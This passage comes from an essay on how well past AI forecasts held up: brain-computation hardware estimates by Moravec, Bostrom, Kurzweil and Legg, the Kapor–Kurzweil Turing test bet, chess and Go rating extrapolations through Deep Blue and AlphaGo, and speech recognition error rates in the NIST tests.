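These estimates differ by a factor of about a thousand, or ten doublings, which would take 10 to 15 years at the growth rates of the time. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom found a much wider range in their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain into software. The computing required depends on how much biological detail the copy needs. Grace (2015) cites their figure of 10^18 operations per second for a network of simplified neurons that exchange pulses. Adding the electrical behaviour within each cell raises the figure to 10^22, and adding the cell's chemistry raises it to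 10^25. The roadmap's full list runs from 10^15 to 10^43, with the highest figure for a copy that tracks individual molecules.

The gap between Moravec's 10^14 and the 10^25 for cell chemistry is about 37 doublings, or 37 to 55 years at the same growth rates. The two figures are for different projects. Someone who understands what a piece of brain does can write an efficient program to do the same thing, as engineers had for parts of the retina. Without that understanding, they have to copy the mechanism, including many details that may turn out not to matter. A forecaster who chooses a low figure is therefore also assuming that researchers will learn a great deal about the brain, or find another design that works as well.

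In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom reported that work on early auditory processing agreed with Moravec's estimate of 10^14 operations per second. He also described the Blue Brain project, which was simulating neurons in much more detail. He calculated that simulating a whole brain in that detail would take about 2 × 10^19 operations per second, 200 times his own upper bound.

Operations per second may also be the wrong thing to count, since the brain has to move information as well as calculate. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses traversed edges per second (TEPS), the number of connections in a network that a machine can follow each second. It puts the brain at between 0.18 × 10^14 and 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS, less than ten times what existing supercomputers could do. By that measure, it cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour to match the brain's performance, and AI Impacts expected the price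 to fall below $100 an hour in seven to fourteen years.

### Where would the software come from?

In *The Singularity*, an interview with Edge, Kurzweil said that many observers accepted that the hardware for human-level AI would arrive within about twenty years, and that the dispute was over software. Critics could point out that computers had improved enormously since 1960, yet AI had disappointed nearly everyone.

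Moravec answered that AI researchers didn't have the faster computers. In the early 1960s they used machines that cost millions of dollars and ran at a good fraction of 1 MIPS. As budgets shrank they bought cheaper machines, and by the late 1980s a typical researcher had a $10,000 workstation that still ran at only about 1 MIPS. The power available to a single AI program began to double every year only after 1990, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Bostrom used the same history to argue that past failures were weak evidence about the future. That is a fair point, but it doesn't rule out other causes of those failures.

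Moravec relied on learning to supply the software. He noted that programmers could tune a 1-MIPS program by hand, but that 100-MIPS programs had too many settings for that and did better when they learned from examples. Programs that read printed text had already made this change. He expected manufacturers to train robots' programs on computers perhaps a thousand times more powerful than a robot could carry, then copy the results into many cheap machines. Companies now develop AI models in much the same way.

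Bostrom hoped neuroscience would show how to build human-level AI. He argued that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, starts out fairly uniform and learns its specialised jobs. In one experiment, researchers had redirected visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, and that cortex became sensitive to visual features. If the brain uses only a few learning rules, engineers might need to discover only those rules and a rough starting structure. His "wild guess" was that this would take fifteen years, until about 2012. He had little faith in backpropagation, the standard way of training artificial neural networks, because he thought it scaled poorly beyond a few thousand neurons. In 2012 researchers used backpropagation to train the much larger networks that began to win vision benchmarks.

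Kurzweil wanted to scan the brain and work out its methods region by region. In his 1995 speech, which he wrote as if looking back from 2030, scientists finish scanning the brain's neurons in 2029. He predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. He set 2045 as the date of the "singularity", when technical progress becomes too fast for unenhanced people to follow. That date depends less on scanning. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* traces it largely to a hardware trend and a guess about how much machine computation would greatly disrupt society.

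The AI researcher Shane Legg reviewed his predictions publicly every year. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) expected the fastest supercomputers to reach 10^18 operations per second by 2020 and thought computing power would probably no longer be the obstacle. He thought the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms, though faster computers would help them search and let them use less efficient ones. He believed neuroscientists already had a good idea of how the brain learns from rewards, but he didn't expect them to explain the cortex soon. Instead, he guessed that machine-learning methods such as deep belief networks, an early form of deep learning, would do what the cortex does within ten years. He noted that graphics cards had made these networks learn about a hundred times faster. Of the four forecasters, Legg came closest to naming the methods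 that later worked.

| Forecast | Operations per second for a brain | Computer | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 |
| | | $1,000 computer | 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 computer | 2020s |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^14 | Fastest supercomputer | 2004–2008 |
| | 10^17 | Fastest supercomputer | 2015–2024 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 computer | About 2020 |
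| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | $1,000 computer | About 2023 |
| Legg, 2009 | None stated | Fastest supercomputer | 10^18 by 2020 |

*(The 1999 forecast is from Kurzweil's book* The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The 2005 one is from* *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited**, the appendix to his book* The Singularity Is Near*.)*

Legg also gave a probability distribution for when human-level AI would arrive. The most likely year was 2025 and the mean was 2028, with a 90 percent chance of arrival between 2018 and 2036. In the comments, Carl Shulman objected that such a confident range needed to explain why other experts disagreed, and he named Josh Tenenbaum, who worked on both AI and the mind, as one who strongly disagreed. Legg replied that few people followed both neuroscience and computing trends, and that those he had asked gave similar dates, though he admitted they were probably unrepresentative.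 In a 2011 interview his forecast was still centered on 2028 but allowed for a much later arrival, with a 10 percent chance by 2018, 50 percent by 2028 and 90 percent by 2050.

At the end of 2011 Legg added a nearer target, an "impressive proto-AGI" that he expected within eight years. This would be a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. The prediction resembles a performance forecast, but without scores it is hard to judge. By the end of 2019 separate programs had learned each of these abilities. In 2022 DeepMind, which Legg co-founded, published Gato, a single network that could describe images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm, but didn't process sound. Legg has kept to his date for the larger goal and, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, still gives even odds that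 by 2028 an artificial agent will be able to do the mental tasks most people can do.

### The bet between Kapor and Kurzweil

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) sets the stakes at $20,000 for charity. The money goes to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins, and otherwise to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online.

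Alan Turing had left many details of his test open, so the two men agreed on rules, which appear in KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002). Three judges exchange text messages with four candidates, one computer and three people, for two hours each. That makes 24 hours of interviews. Each judge then decides whether each candidate is human and ranks all four from least to most human. To pass, the computer has to meet both of these conditions:

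- At least two of the three judges think it is human.
- Its median rank is at least as high as the median ranks of two of the three people.

A computer that only just seemed human might meet the first condition and fail the second. A committee with one member for each side and a third who represents neither chooses the judges. The rules also allow trials before 2029 if whoever calls for one pays for it. With regular trials, observers could have followed the judges' rankings from year to year.

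Kapor argued that a computer has no body, senses or feelings, so a clever judge could expose it by asking about experiences that people share. He didn't think a machine could fill this gap by reading, because people can't fully put into words most of what they know about physical and emotional life. He also thought that calling the brain a computer was a metaphor, like earlier scientists' comparison of the brain to a telephone switchboard, and that Kurzweil had stretched it too far.

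Kurzweil agreed that software was the harder problem. He expected ordinary silicon chips to match the brain before 2020, and tiny scanners to travel through its blood vessels within 20 to 25 years. He thought the brain's initial design was simple enough for engineers to handle, since the human genome contains only about 23 million bytes once the repetition is removed. He also thought that a machine with basic language could read everything people had written. His *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* calls the point about learning from experience Kapor's most compelling argument, and answers that machines would have real or virtual bodies and could learn by dealing with people. Kurzweil accepted that a machine would have to be better than a person to pass the Turing test, because it would need to invent a convincing life story.

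The odds have moved towards Kurzweil. In October 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave him an 85 percent chance of winning, in response to the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020). If he wins, his reasons will have been only partly right. Today's language models learned mainly from text, as he expected of a machine that had mastered basic language, but their designers did not build them by scanning brains. Their success also weakens Kapor's argument about books, because people evidently put more of their experience into writing than he thought. Two hours with a determined judge is still a much harder test than ordinary conversation.

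### Did the hardware arrive on time?

Bostrom's dates for supercomputers were right. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second by October 2005, within his range of 2004 to 2008 for the lower estimate. IBM's Summit passed 10^17 in 2018, within his range of 2015 to 2024 for the upper estimate. Legg's prediction of 10^18 by 2020 was slightly early. Japan's Fugaku, the fastest supercomputer that year, reached about 4.4 × 10^17 on the standard speed test, and the American machine Frontier passed 10^18 in 2022.

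The forecasts for cheap computers are harder to score, because graphics cards and ordinary processors differ so much in speed. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card, launched in January 2025 at $1,999, performs about 10^14 operations per second in standard 32-bit arithmetic. A thousand dollars therefore bought about half of Moravec's target five years before his deadline, not counting the rest of the computer. An ordinary desktop processor with sixteen cores, five billion cycles per second and perhaps four instructions per cycle reaches about 320,000 MIPS, roughly 1/300 of Moravec's figure. Graphics cards are fast because they do many simple calculations at once, which suits neural networks well but not every program.

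By 2009 Moravec thought progress had slowed. In a passage Grace quotes, he estimated that a home computer ran at about 10,000 MIPS and would take another 20 or 30 years to match the brain. If the yearly doubling he reported in 1998 had continued from 500 MIPS, home computers would have reached about a million MIPS by 2009. Grace, however, knew of no evidence that prices had stopped falling as before, and found that hardware prices in 2015 agreed with Moravec's earlier estimates. Moravec and Grace may have been counting different kinds of hardware.

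Kurzweil was too optimistic on either measure. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 operations per second by about 2023, but at 2025 prices the graphics card delivers about 5 × 10^13 for that sum, 200 times less. Graphics cards can work faster with less precise numbers, which neural networks often tolerate, but this only narrows the gap. Part of the error came from expecting growth to keep speeding up. Kurzweil reported in Scientific American that the doubling time had fallen from three years in the first half of the twentieth century to one year. A 200-fold gap is fewer than eight doublings, so he would have been only about a decade early if hardware had kept doubling every 12 to 18 months.

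Even the hardware forecasts that proved accurate did not predict when human-level AI would arrive. When Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power in 2005, Bostrom wrote that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred in recent years. In 2008 he added that he had only meant to outline a case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he put the probability below 50 percent.

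## How well could chess and Go strength be forecast?

People who predicted human-level AI from hardware trends had to guess how much computing a brain does. Chess forecasters did not need to guess this, because they could measure how well programs already played. They drew one line through the ratings of the best programs and another through the ratings of the best people, and looked for the year the lines would meet. Forecasters who did this between 1986 and 1994 got dates from 1994 to 1998, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997. Go also had a scale of strength and about thirty years of data, but a program beat one of the world's best players years before most experts expected.

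### One scale for people and programs

Arpad Elo, a physics professor who chaired the US Chess Federation's rating committee from 1959 to 1976, described his system in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978). His formula for a player's expected share of the points also works in reverse. A player who wins a share *p* of the points has performed above the opponents' average rating by

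400 × log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*))

By the summer of 1990, according to Hsu and colleagues, Deep Thought had scored 86 percent, or 12 points, in 14 games against international masters, who rank just below grandmasters. That put its performance about 310 rating points above its opponents. If these masters averaged 2400, the rating required for the title, Deep Thought was playing at about 2710. If it had lost one of the games it won, the estimate would have been 85 points lower. Chess programs took about two years to improve that much, so a single game could shift an estimate of their progress by about two years.

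Chess programs earned ratings the same way people did, by playing in tournaments. In 1967 MacHack VI, written by the MIT student Richard Greenblatt, entered local tournaments and beat a player rated 1500. ChessBase, a publisher of chess software, puts the program's official US rating at about 1523. Later programs also played in human events, so a forecaster could plot a computer from 1967, a computer from 1985 and the world champion on one chart.

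The top human chess rating rose only 35 points between 1972 and 1997, so a forecaster could treat it as a nearly fixed target and concentrate on the programs. The Spectator (1986) gives Bobby Fischer's rating in 1972 as 2785 and Kasparov's in 1986 as 2740. By the spring of 1997 Kasparov had reached 2820.

### Extending the line

In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrongly predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A bet made in 1968 shows how much knowing the rate of progress would have helped forecasters. L. Stephen Coles describes the bet in the Dr. Dobb's article *Computer Chess* (1994). John McCarthy told David Levy, then the Scottish champion, that a program would be able to beat him in ten years. Levy bet £500 that it wouldn't, and three other researchers later joined McCarthy's side.

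Coles gives Levy's rating as 2440, about 920 points above MacHack's. Programs had to gain over 90 points a year to close that gap in ten years. They gained 40 to 50, and Levy won the bet in 1978 by beating the program Chess 4.7 with a score of 4.5 to 1.5. At that rate, a program would have caught up with him between 1986 and 1991, and Deep Thought beat him 4–0 in 1989. McCarthy couldn't have made this calculation in 1968, because programs had just begun to play in human tournaments and nobody knew how fast they would improve.

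By 1986 the record of computer chess was long enough to extrapolate. Levy's *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?*, published that year, extrapolated to 1994. Other figures from the time give nearly the same date if programs gained 50 points a year. The chess machine Belle passed 2200 in 1983, 540 points below Kasparov's 1986 rating, and at that rate programs would close the gap in just under eleven years, around the start of 1994. At 40 points a year they would need thirteen and a half years, until late 1996 or early 1997. Both rates fit the historical data reasonably well, but they give dates almost three years apart.

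Kurzweil used a rate between the two. In his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines* he predicted that a computer would beat the world champion by the end of the decade. He later explained that programs were gaining about 45 points a year while the best human play stayed about the same, which implied that programs would overtake the best humans in 1998.

### What players and programmers expected

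Experts who relied on judgement disagreed far more. A panel at a 1984 computing conference couldn't agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. In January 1988 a journalist asked Kasparov whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, and he answered "No way". Ten months later Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, a grandmaster who had once been a contender for the world title.

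Answers to the poll at the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton varied widely. In a newsgroup discussion with Phelps, Whitley reported a mean of 2005 but read the median as about 2000. The mean was later because a few people gave very distant dates. Hsu answered 1994, the chess programmer Larry Kaufman 1995, and David Cahlander "never". Levy answered 2014, which suggests that he didn't trust his own graph.

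Robert Hyatt, the author of the program Cray Blitz, answered 2000 in the poll, but by 1993 his estimate was between 2010 and 2020. He had spent a couple of years working on isolated passed pawns, which no enemy pawn can stop and no friendly pawn can protect. Hyatt could usually tell whether such a pawn would win the game or become a burden, but his program couldn't search far enough ahead to find out. At a recent tournament, it had reached a solid position, created an isolated passed pawn, and become so tied up defending the pawn that it was lucky to draw. Hyatt concluded that programs needed better chess knowledge, and that this would take a long time.

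He was right about the knowledge. IBM hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin to work full-time on Deep Blue from August 1996, and Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, thought the machine's biggest improvement was in how it judged positions. But the work took months, not decades. Experts on a problem can easily overestimate how long it will take to solve, especially when they can't yet see how to solve it.

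Others were too optimistic. Hsu and colleagues thought in 1990 that their next machine might beat Kasparov "perhaps as soon as 1992". Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery predicted in Compute!'s *Deep Thought* (1990) that a computer would be world champion within four years.

A few people had bet money on a stated rating. In 1985 Steven Edwards, a computer engineer who took part in the newsgroup discussion, bet $50 that a program would reach a US rating of 2400 by the end of 1990. This was a proper performance forecast, with a score, a scale and a deadline. It was a fairly safe bet, since Belle had passed 2200 two years earlier and programs needed to gain only about 30 points a year. Hitech reached 2400 about a year early. Edwards then bet double or nothing that a program would equal the world champion by the end of 1995, either in rating or by winning a match. No program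 had the rating by then. But in August 1994 Chess Genius, running on an ordinary Pentium, knocked Kasparov out of a London tournament, 1.5 to 0.5, in games with 25 minutes per player. Edwards had not specified how long the games had to be, so he could at least have argued that he had won.

### Two dates from the same article

Coles published the most explicit calculation. On his chart, programs had gained 800 rating points in 20 years, or 40 a year, while the best human rating had risen 40 points, or 2 a year. He calculated that the two lines would meet in 1997 at a rating of about 2820, plus or minus 10.

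Working back from that point, the human line was at 2812 in 1993 and the program line at 2660. But Coles also gives the rating of the strongest program of the time, Deep Thought II, as "2,550-plus". That is up to 110 points below his line. Starting from the program's actual rating of about 2550 gives

(2812 − 2550) / 38 = 262 / 38 ≈ 6.9 years

and moves the crossing from 1997 to about 2000. Neither starting point is obviously better. A fitted line smooths out the errors in individual ratings, while the latest rating shows whether programs have recently fallen behind the trend.

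The latest rating was uncertain. Regan notes that Moravec's chart puts Deep Thought II near 2700. Starting there would bring the date forward to about 1996. The scales may also have differed. Hsu and colleagues put Kasparov's record at about 2900 in 1990, well above his international rating of 2820 in 1997, probably because US ratings ran higher. If Coles compared a US rating for the machine with international ratings for people, he understated the gap. Correcting for 80 points would add two years. His margin of plus or minus 10 points, or about three months, was much too narrow.

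Coles wasn't sure the straight-line trend would hold. Something unforeseen could speed programs up, he noted, or they could level off near human strength if each further improvement became harder. Later in the article he suggested that IBM's planned machine with 1,000 chess processors might bring the win forward to 1994. Citing only his 1997 date overstates his accuracy, because it was the best of his guesses.

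### How accurate were the forecasts?

Deep Blue won the match of May 1997 by 3.5 points to 2.5.

| Forecast | Made in | Method | Date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy's graph | 1986 | Line through program ratings | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Hsu's answer in Edmonton | 1989 | Judgement | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Edmonton median | 1989 | Poll | About 2000 | 3 years late |
| Edmonton mean | 1989 | Poll | 2005 | 8 years late |
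| Levy's answer in Edmonton | 1989 | Judgement | 2014 | 17 years late |
| Kurzweil | 1990 | 45 points a year | 1998 | 1 year late |
| Hsu and colleagues | 1990 | Planned speed of the next machine | 1992 at the earliest | 5 years early |
| Adams | 1990 | Unstated | By 1994 | 3 years early |
| Hyatt | 1993 | Judgement | 2010–2020 | 13–23 years late |
| Coles's lines | 1994 | Two fitted lines | 1997 | Correct |
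| Coles's rate from Deep Thought II's rating | 1994 | Latest rating plus trend | About 2000 | 3 years late |

The extrapolations of ratings all missed by at most three years, while individual judgements missed by up to 23 years, not counting the people who said "never". This is good evidence for extrapolation in chess, but it is weaker than the number of rows suggests, because Levy, Kurzweil and Coles used much of the same data, and because people are more likely to remember a graph that turned out to be right.

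After the match, Levy (1997) reviewed who had been nearly right and how far off they were. He then used the results to consider whether Deep Blue had become stronger than Kasparov, and cautiously placed the machine among the world's four best players, with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand.

Even a week earlier, most specialists had not expected the result. Kasparov had beaten Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996 after losing the first game, and Schaeffer and Plaat report that most experts predicted he would again score at least four points out of six. They would have been less confident if they had considered the trend in machine chess. The day before the last game, the computer scientist Joseph Traub wrote that past improvements had led people to predict a computer champion by the late 1990s (message forwarded in Farber 1997, *Deep Blue*). The experts who favoured Kasparov seem to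 have relied on the machine's play fifteen months earlier, although IBM had since doubled its speed and improved its chess knowledge.

The two newsgroup readers who guessed 1996 for a single game were right. One of them also thought that no champion would ever agree to a match against a machine that could win. Another reader, Abhay Thorat, replied that the champion would play for "lots & lots" of money, and the 1997 match had a prize fund of $1.1 million.

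### Was Deep Blue the better player?

A match is a short and noisy test of playing strength. Deep Blue scored 58 percent against Kasparov, the expected score under Elo's formula for a player about 58 points stronger. But six games are too few to establish such a small difference. If two equally strong players draw half their games, each will win 39 percent of six-game matches, and the other 23 percent will end level. A player 100 points weaker will still win about one match in ten. Since programs gained 40 to 50 points a year, a machine could win a match two years before it was as strong as the champion, or lose one well after it had become stronger. Even a perfect forecast of the ratings could therefore have missed the date of the first match win by a few years.

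Much of the result depended on chance. Kasparov resigned the second game in a position that analysts soon found he could have drawn. If he had drawn it and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3. In the last game he played a well-known opening mistake on move seven, perhaps by making two planned moves in the wrong order, and lost in 19 moves. Schaeffer and Plaat thought Kasparov had played better chess overall but failed to use his chances. They didn't accept that the best computer was now better than the best human.

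Regan tried to settle such questions by rating players on their moves instead of their results. He judged the moves by comparing them with the choices of a much stronger later program, Rybka 3. For the 1997 match, this gives Deep Blue a rating of 2850 and Kasparov 2585, which contradicts Schaeffer and Plaat. But the margins of error are 190 and 260 points, so the ranges overlap. The same method puts Deep Blue 305 points ahead in the 1996 match, which it lost 4–2. Regan warns that his method partly measures how closely a player resembles Rybka, and Deep Blue, as a computer, unsurprisingly plays more like Rybka than Kasparov does.

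More games would have helped, and Kasparov challenged IBM to a ten-game rematch, but Regan's list of major events between people and computers has none for Deep Blue after 1997. The list does include a 4–4 draw between Deep Fritz and Vladimir Kramnik in 2002, and in 2003 Kasparov drew matches with both Deep Junior and Fritz X3D. Computers soon won by clear margins. Hydra beat the English grandmaster Michael Adams 5.5–0.5 in 2005, and Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2 in 2006.

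AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) therefore uses ratings and moves the date from 1997 to 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, passing Kasparov's record of 2851. By this standard the mean of the Edmonton poll was one year early, Kurzweil was eight years early and Coles nine. However, the Swedish ratings came from games between programs, which Regan points out don't connect to the human rating system. The even matches of 2002 and 2003 suggest that programs on ordinary computers had caught up some time before 2006.

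The 1997 date also depended on IBM's decision to work for about seven years on a special machine. Without Deep Blue, a computer would probably have first won a match at full time limits between 2002 and 2006. Levy's graph would then have been about ten years early, even though the programs he plotted would have improved just as they did.

### One stone a year in Go

Two Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, which gives the game a natural measure of strength. Amateur ranks follow this handicap, so a player three ranks weaker gets about three extra stones to make the game roughly even. Learners' ranks, called kyu, count down to 1 as players improve, and stronger players' ranks, called dan, count up from 1. As in chess, people and programs could be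 ranked on the same scale.

Grace's estimate of one stone a year drew partly on the Ing Cup, a computer Go tournament that ran until 2000. Each year the winning program played trainee professionals, usually in their early teens, with large prizes for winning with fewer handicap stones. Programs improved by slightly less than a stone a year, but unevenly, partly because the rules lowered the handicap in steps of two stones. The record handicap fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, and during another period it didn't change for three years.

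Later figures came from KGS, a website where people and programs played each other and received ranks. The program Zen19 gained close to one dan a year there between 2009 and 2013. A separate list of programs that had kept a rank for at least 20 games in a row showed about the same rate. These ranks were more reliable than earlier ones, because few programs had previously played in human tournaments. David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, warned Grace's readers that estimates from before KGS were poor. Programmers also changed computers between events, often using faster ones for important tournaments, so the ranks reflected improvements in both programs and hardware.

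In 1997 the computer scientist John Tromp, an amateur Go player of about 2 dan, bet the programmer Darren Cook $1,000 that no program would beat him in a match by the end of 2010. Tromp beat The Many Faces of Go 4–0 in the last days of that year, but lost a rematch against Zen 3–1 just over a year later. Cook's forecast, made thirteen years in advance, was only about one year too early, much like the better forecasts in chess.

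In March 2014 the program Crazy Stone beat the professional Norimoto Yoda with a handicap of four stones. If programs improved by one stone a year, they would play such a professional on equal terms in about 2018, and the best players perhaps a year or so later. Experts expected it to take longer. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, told *Wired* that spring that it might take ten years, but added that he didn't like to make predictions. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that programs were gaining about one dan a year, and at that rate might beat the world champion in about a decade.

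### How AlphaGo broke the trend

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1. In two years, programs had gone from needing four stones against a professional to beating a stronger one without any, a gain of about four stones at twice the usual rate. Coulom's and Bostrom's forecasts were off by about eight years. The handicap calculation predicted a date two or three years too late. That error was no larger than the error in Levy's 1986 forecast, but Levy was looking eight years ahead and this forecast covered only four.

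Earlier Go programs had used Monte Carlo tree search. To choose a move, the program played many quick, partly random games from the current position to the end, and spent more effort on moves that led to more wins. This avoided the need for a simple way to tell who was ahead in the middle of a Go game, which programmers had failed to find for decades. A chess program can get a rough idea by counting pieces.

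AlphaGo kept the search and added two kinds of neural network. DeepMind trained one on about 30 million positions from games on KGS, until it could predict a strong human player's next move 57 percent of the time. The program used these predictions to choose which moves to examine. DeepMind then improved that network by having it play against versions of itself, and used positions from more such games to train another network to estimate who would win. The program could then use this estimate to judge a position, in addition to playing the game out.

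David Silver's team at DeepMind described AlphaGo in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016) and rated it against other programs on an Elo scale, where 230 points correspond to about one amateur rank.

| Program | Hardware during play | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 32 processors | 1929 |
| AlphaGo on one machine | 48 processors, 8 graphics processors | 2890 |
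| AlphaGo on many machines | 1,202 processors, 176 graphics processors | 3140 |

The version on one machine was 961 points ahead of Crazy Stone, or just over four ranks. At the old rate, programs would have needed about four years to improve that much. Running on many machines added another 250 points, or about one rank. Most of the lead didn't depend on the extra machines, though the single-machine version also had more powerful hardware than its rivals. With just one graphics processor and two seconds per move, AlphaGo was still rated about 2200, some 270 points above Crazy Stone. That comparison leaves out training, which took about four weeks on 50 graphics processors. The effects of the new method and the extra computing can't be fully separated, since the neural networks would have been impractical to train without that computing.

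AlphaGo also improved between its two matches. DeepMind later rated the version that played Lee at 3739, almost 600 points above the one that had beaten Fan. This was a gain of more than two and a half ranks in five months, although ratings among versions of one program can exaggerate the difference. Lee had studied the games against Fan and expected to win 5–0 or 4–1. He was judging AlphaGo by an older version, as most experts had judged Deep Blue before its second match with Kasparov.

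Someone who followed neural network research would have had some warning. In December 2014, researchers from Toronto, Google and DeepMind described a network that predicted 55 percent of expert moves and nearly always beat GNU Go, a traditional Go program, without looking ahead. Charts of tournament results did not include this information. A forecaster in early 2015 could have started from the one-stone trend and moved the date earlier, though it would have been hard to say by how much.

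Chess programs also improved in jumps. Monty Newborn, who co-organised the first computer chess championship in 1970, recalls in an interview quoted by ChessBase that a technique called iterative deepening took programs from a good club standard to almost master level in a year or two. The program searches one move deep, then two, then three, and uses each search to decide what to examine first in the next. The improvement was roughly 300 points on the US rating scale, which normally took six or seven years. Slower periods offset such jumps in the long run, so a chess forecaster looking ten years ahead could mostly ignore them. In Go, the jump came when programs were only about four stones behind, and it was large enough to close the gap.

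A good scale and a long series of scores were therefore enough to estimate when programs would reach a given level at the usual rate of improvement, but not to tell whether that rate would last. In 2017 DeepMind applied a similar method to chess with AlphaZero, which learned only by playing itself. According to AI Impacts, its rating appeared to be just below 3500. The top rating on the Swedish list rose from 2902 in 2006 to 3558 in 2020, or 47 points a year, and a straight line between those ratings passes through about 3420 in 2017. The scales are only loosely comparable, but AlphaZero seems to have been less than two years ahead of the chess trend. Chess programmers had already spent decades improving how their programs judged positions, so neural networks had less to add than in Go, where programs had never judged positions well.

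## What was forecast for speech recognition, translation and vision?

Outside games, speech recognition had the best record of scores. Its researchers had a standard measure by the late 1980s, and a US government institute used it in regular public tests. They also published several forecasts, which were rare in translation and in computer vision, the recognition of objects in images. But the speech tests kept changing, unlike the scale used for decades in chess, which made it hard to tell how fast recognisers were improving.

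### Word error rate and the NIST tests

Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a machine's transcript, divided by the number of words spoken. Suppose somebody says the eight words "we will meet at the station at noon", and the machine writes "we meet at the nation at noon today". It dropped "will", replaced "station" with "nation" and added "today", so its error rate is 3/8, or 37.5 percent. Because added words count, a very bad transcript can score above 100 percent. Every error counts the same, even though "nation" for "station" does more harm than "uh" for "um".

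The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has supported speech research since 1987 by giving laboratories the same recordings and scoring their transcripts, according to *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments*. In NIST's March 2000 test on telephone conversations, the best single system, from Cambridge University, got 15.2 percent of words wrong, missed 7.7 percent and added 2.5 percent, for a total error rate of 25.4 percent (NIST, 2000).

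The first tests used speech read aloud. *The Rich Transcription 2007 Meeting Recognition Evaluation*, by Fiscus, Ajot and Garofolo, charts the results from 1988 on, as vocabularies grew from 1,000 words to 5,000 and then 20,000. Error rates fell quickly on each new task, and the managers of the research programmes then chose a harder one. In 1995 NIST tried recordings of a radio business programme, and the best system got 27 percent of the words wrong. In later tests on radio and television news, the lowest error rate was 16.2 percent in 1997 and 13.5 percent in 1998 (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results*, 1998). The 1998 winner needed about 2,000 hours of computing for each hour of sound. Systems limited to ten hours did almost as well, at 16.1 percent.

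In 2002 researchers began to work on transcribing meetings, where people interrupt each other and sit far from the microphone. Fiscus and colleagues explain that the field needed a harder problem because error rates on broadcast news were by then falling toward six times the human rate. Machines were still far less accurate than people, but testing them takes more work as they improve. Human transcribers disagree about some words, and once a machine makes few mistakes, those disagreements account for much of its measured error. Testers then need much longer recordings or very carefully checked transcripts.

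Progress on transcribing meetings was uneven. With microphones on the table, the best error rate for conference meetings was 53.6 percent in 2004, 38.1 in 2005, 46.3 in 2006 and 40.6 in 2007. With a microphone on each speaker's head, it fell from 32.7 percent to 25.9 in the first year and then hardly moved. Each year's test used new recordings, so nobody could tell from these numbers alone whether the systems got worse in 2006 or the meetings were harder to transcribe.

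### Did progress on conversation stop?

By 2010 some observers thought speech recognition had stalled. Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?* discusses an essay in which Robert Fortner declared the technology dead. Accuracy had supposedly topped out at 80 percent in 2001, and researchers who checked again in 2006 found no change. *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*, a reply in the trade magazine Speech Technology, compared Fortner's verdict to declaring aeronautical engineering dead because airliners couldn't fly to the moon.

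The dates in Fortner's story don't fit the record. From 2002 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, paid for a speech programme called EARS. It tracked progress on a fixed set of recordings and kept the transcripts secret so that nobody could tune a system to them. On telephone conversations, systems that existed in 2002 had an error rate of 27.8 percent, according to *EARS STT Overview* (Woodland, 2004). The best result in 2003 was 17.4 percent. In 2004 a joint American and French system reached 13.5 percent, about half the 2002 rate, according to *The 2004 BBN/LIMSI 20xRT English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues, 2005).

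Progress seems to have stalled after that. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) gives the error rate on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations, as 14 percent "just a few years ago". The recordings differ, but 13.5 percent in 2004 and 14 percent several years later suggest little progress in between. People outside the field couldn't easily see this, because NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* page lists no tests of English telephone speech after 2004. The series covered only meetings from 2005 to 2009, so a forecaster in 2010 had no official score for telephone speech less than six years old.

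### Church's tenfold decline

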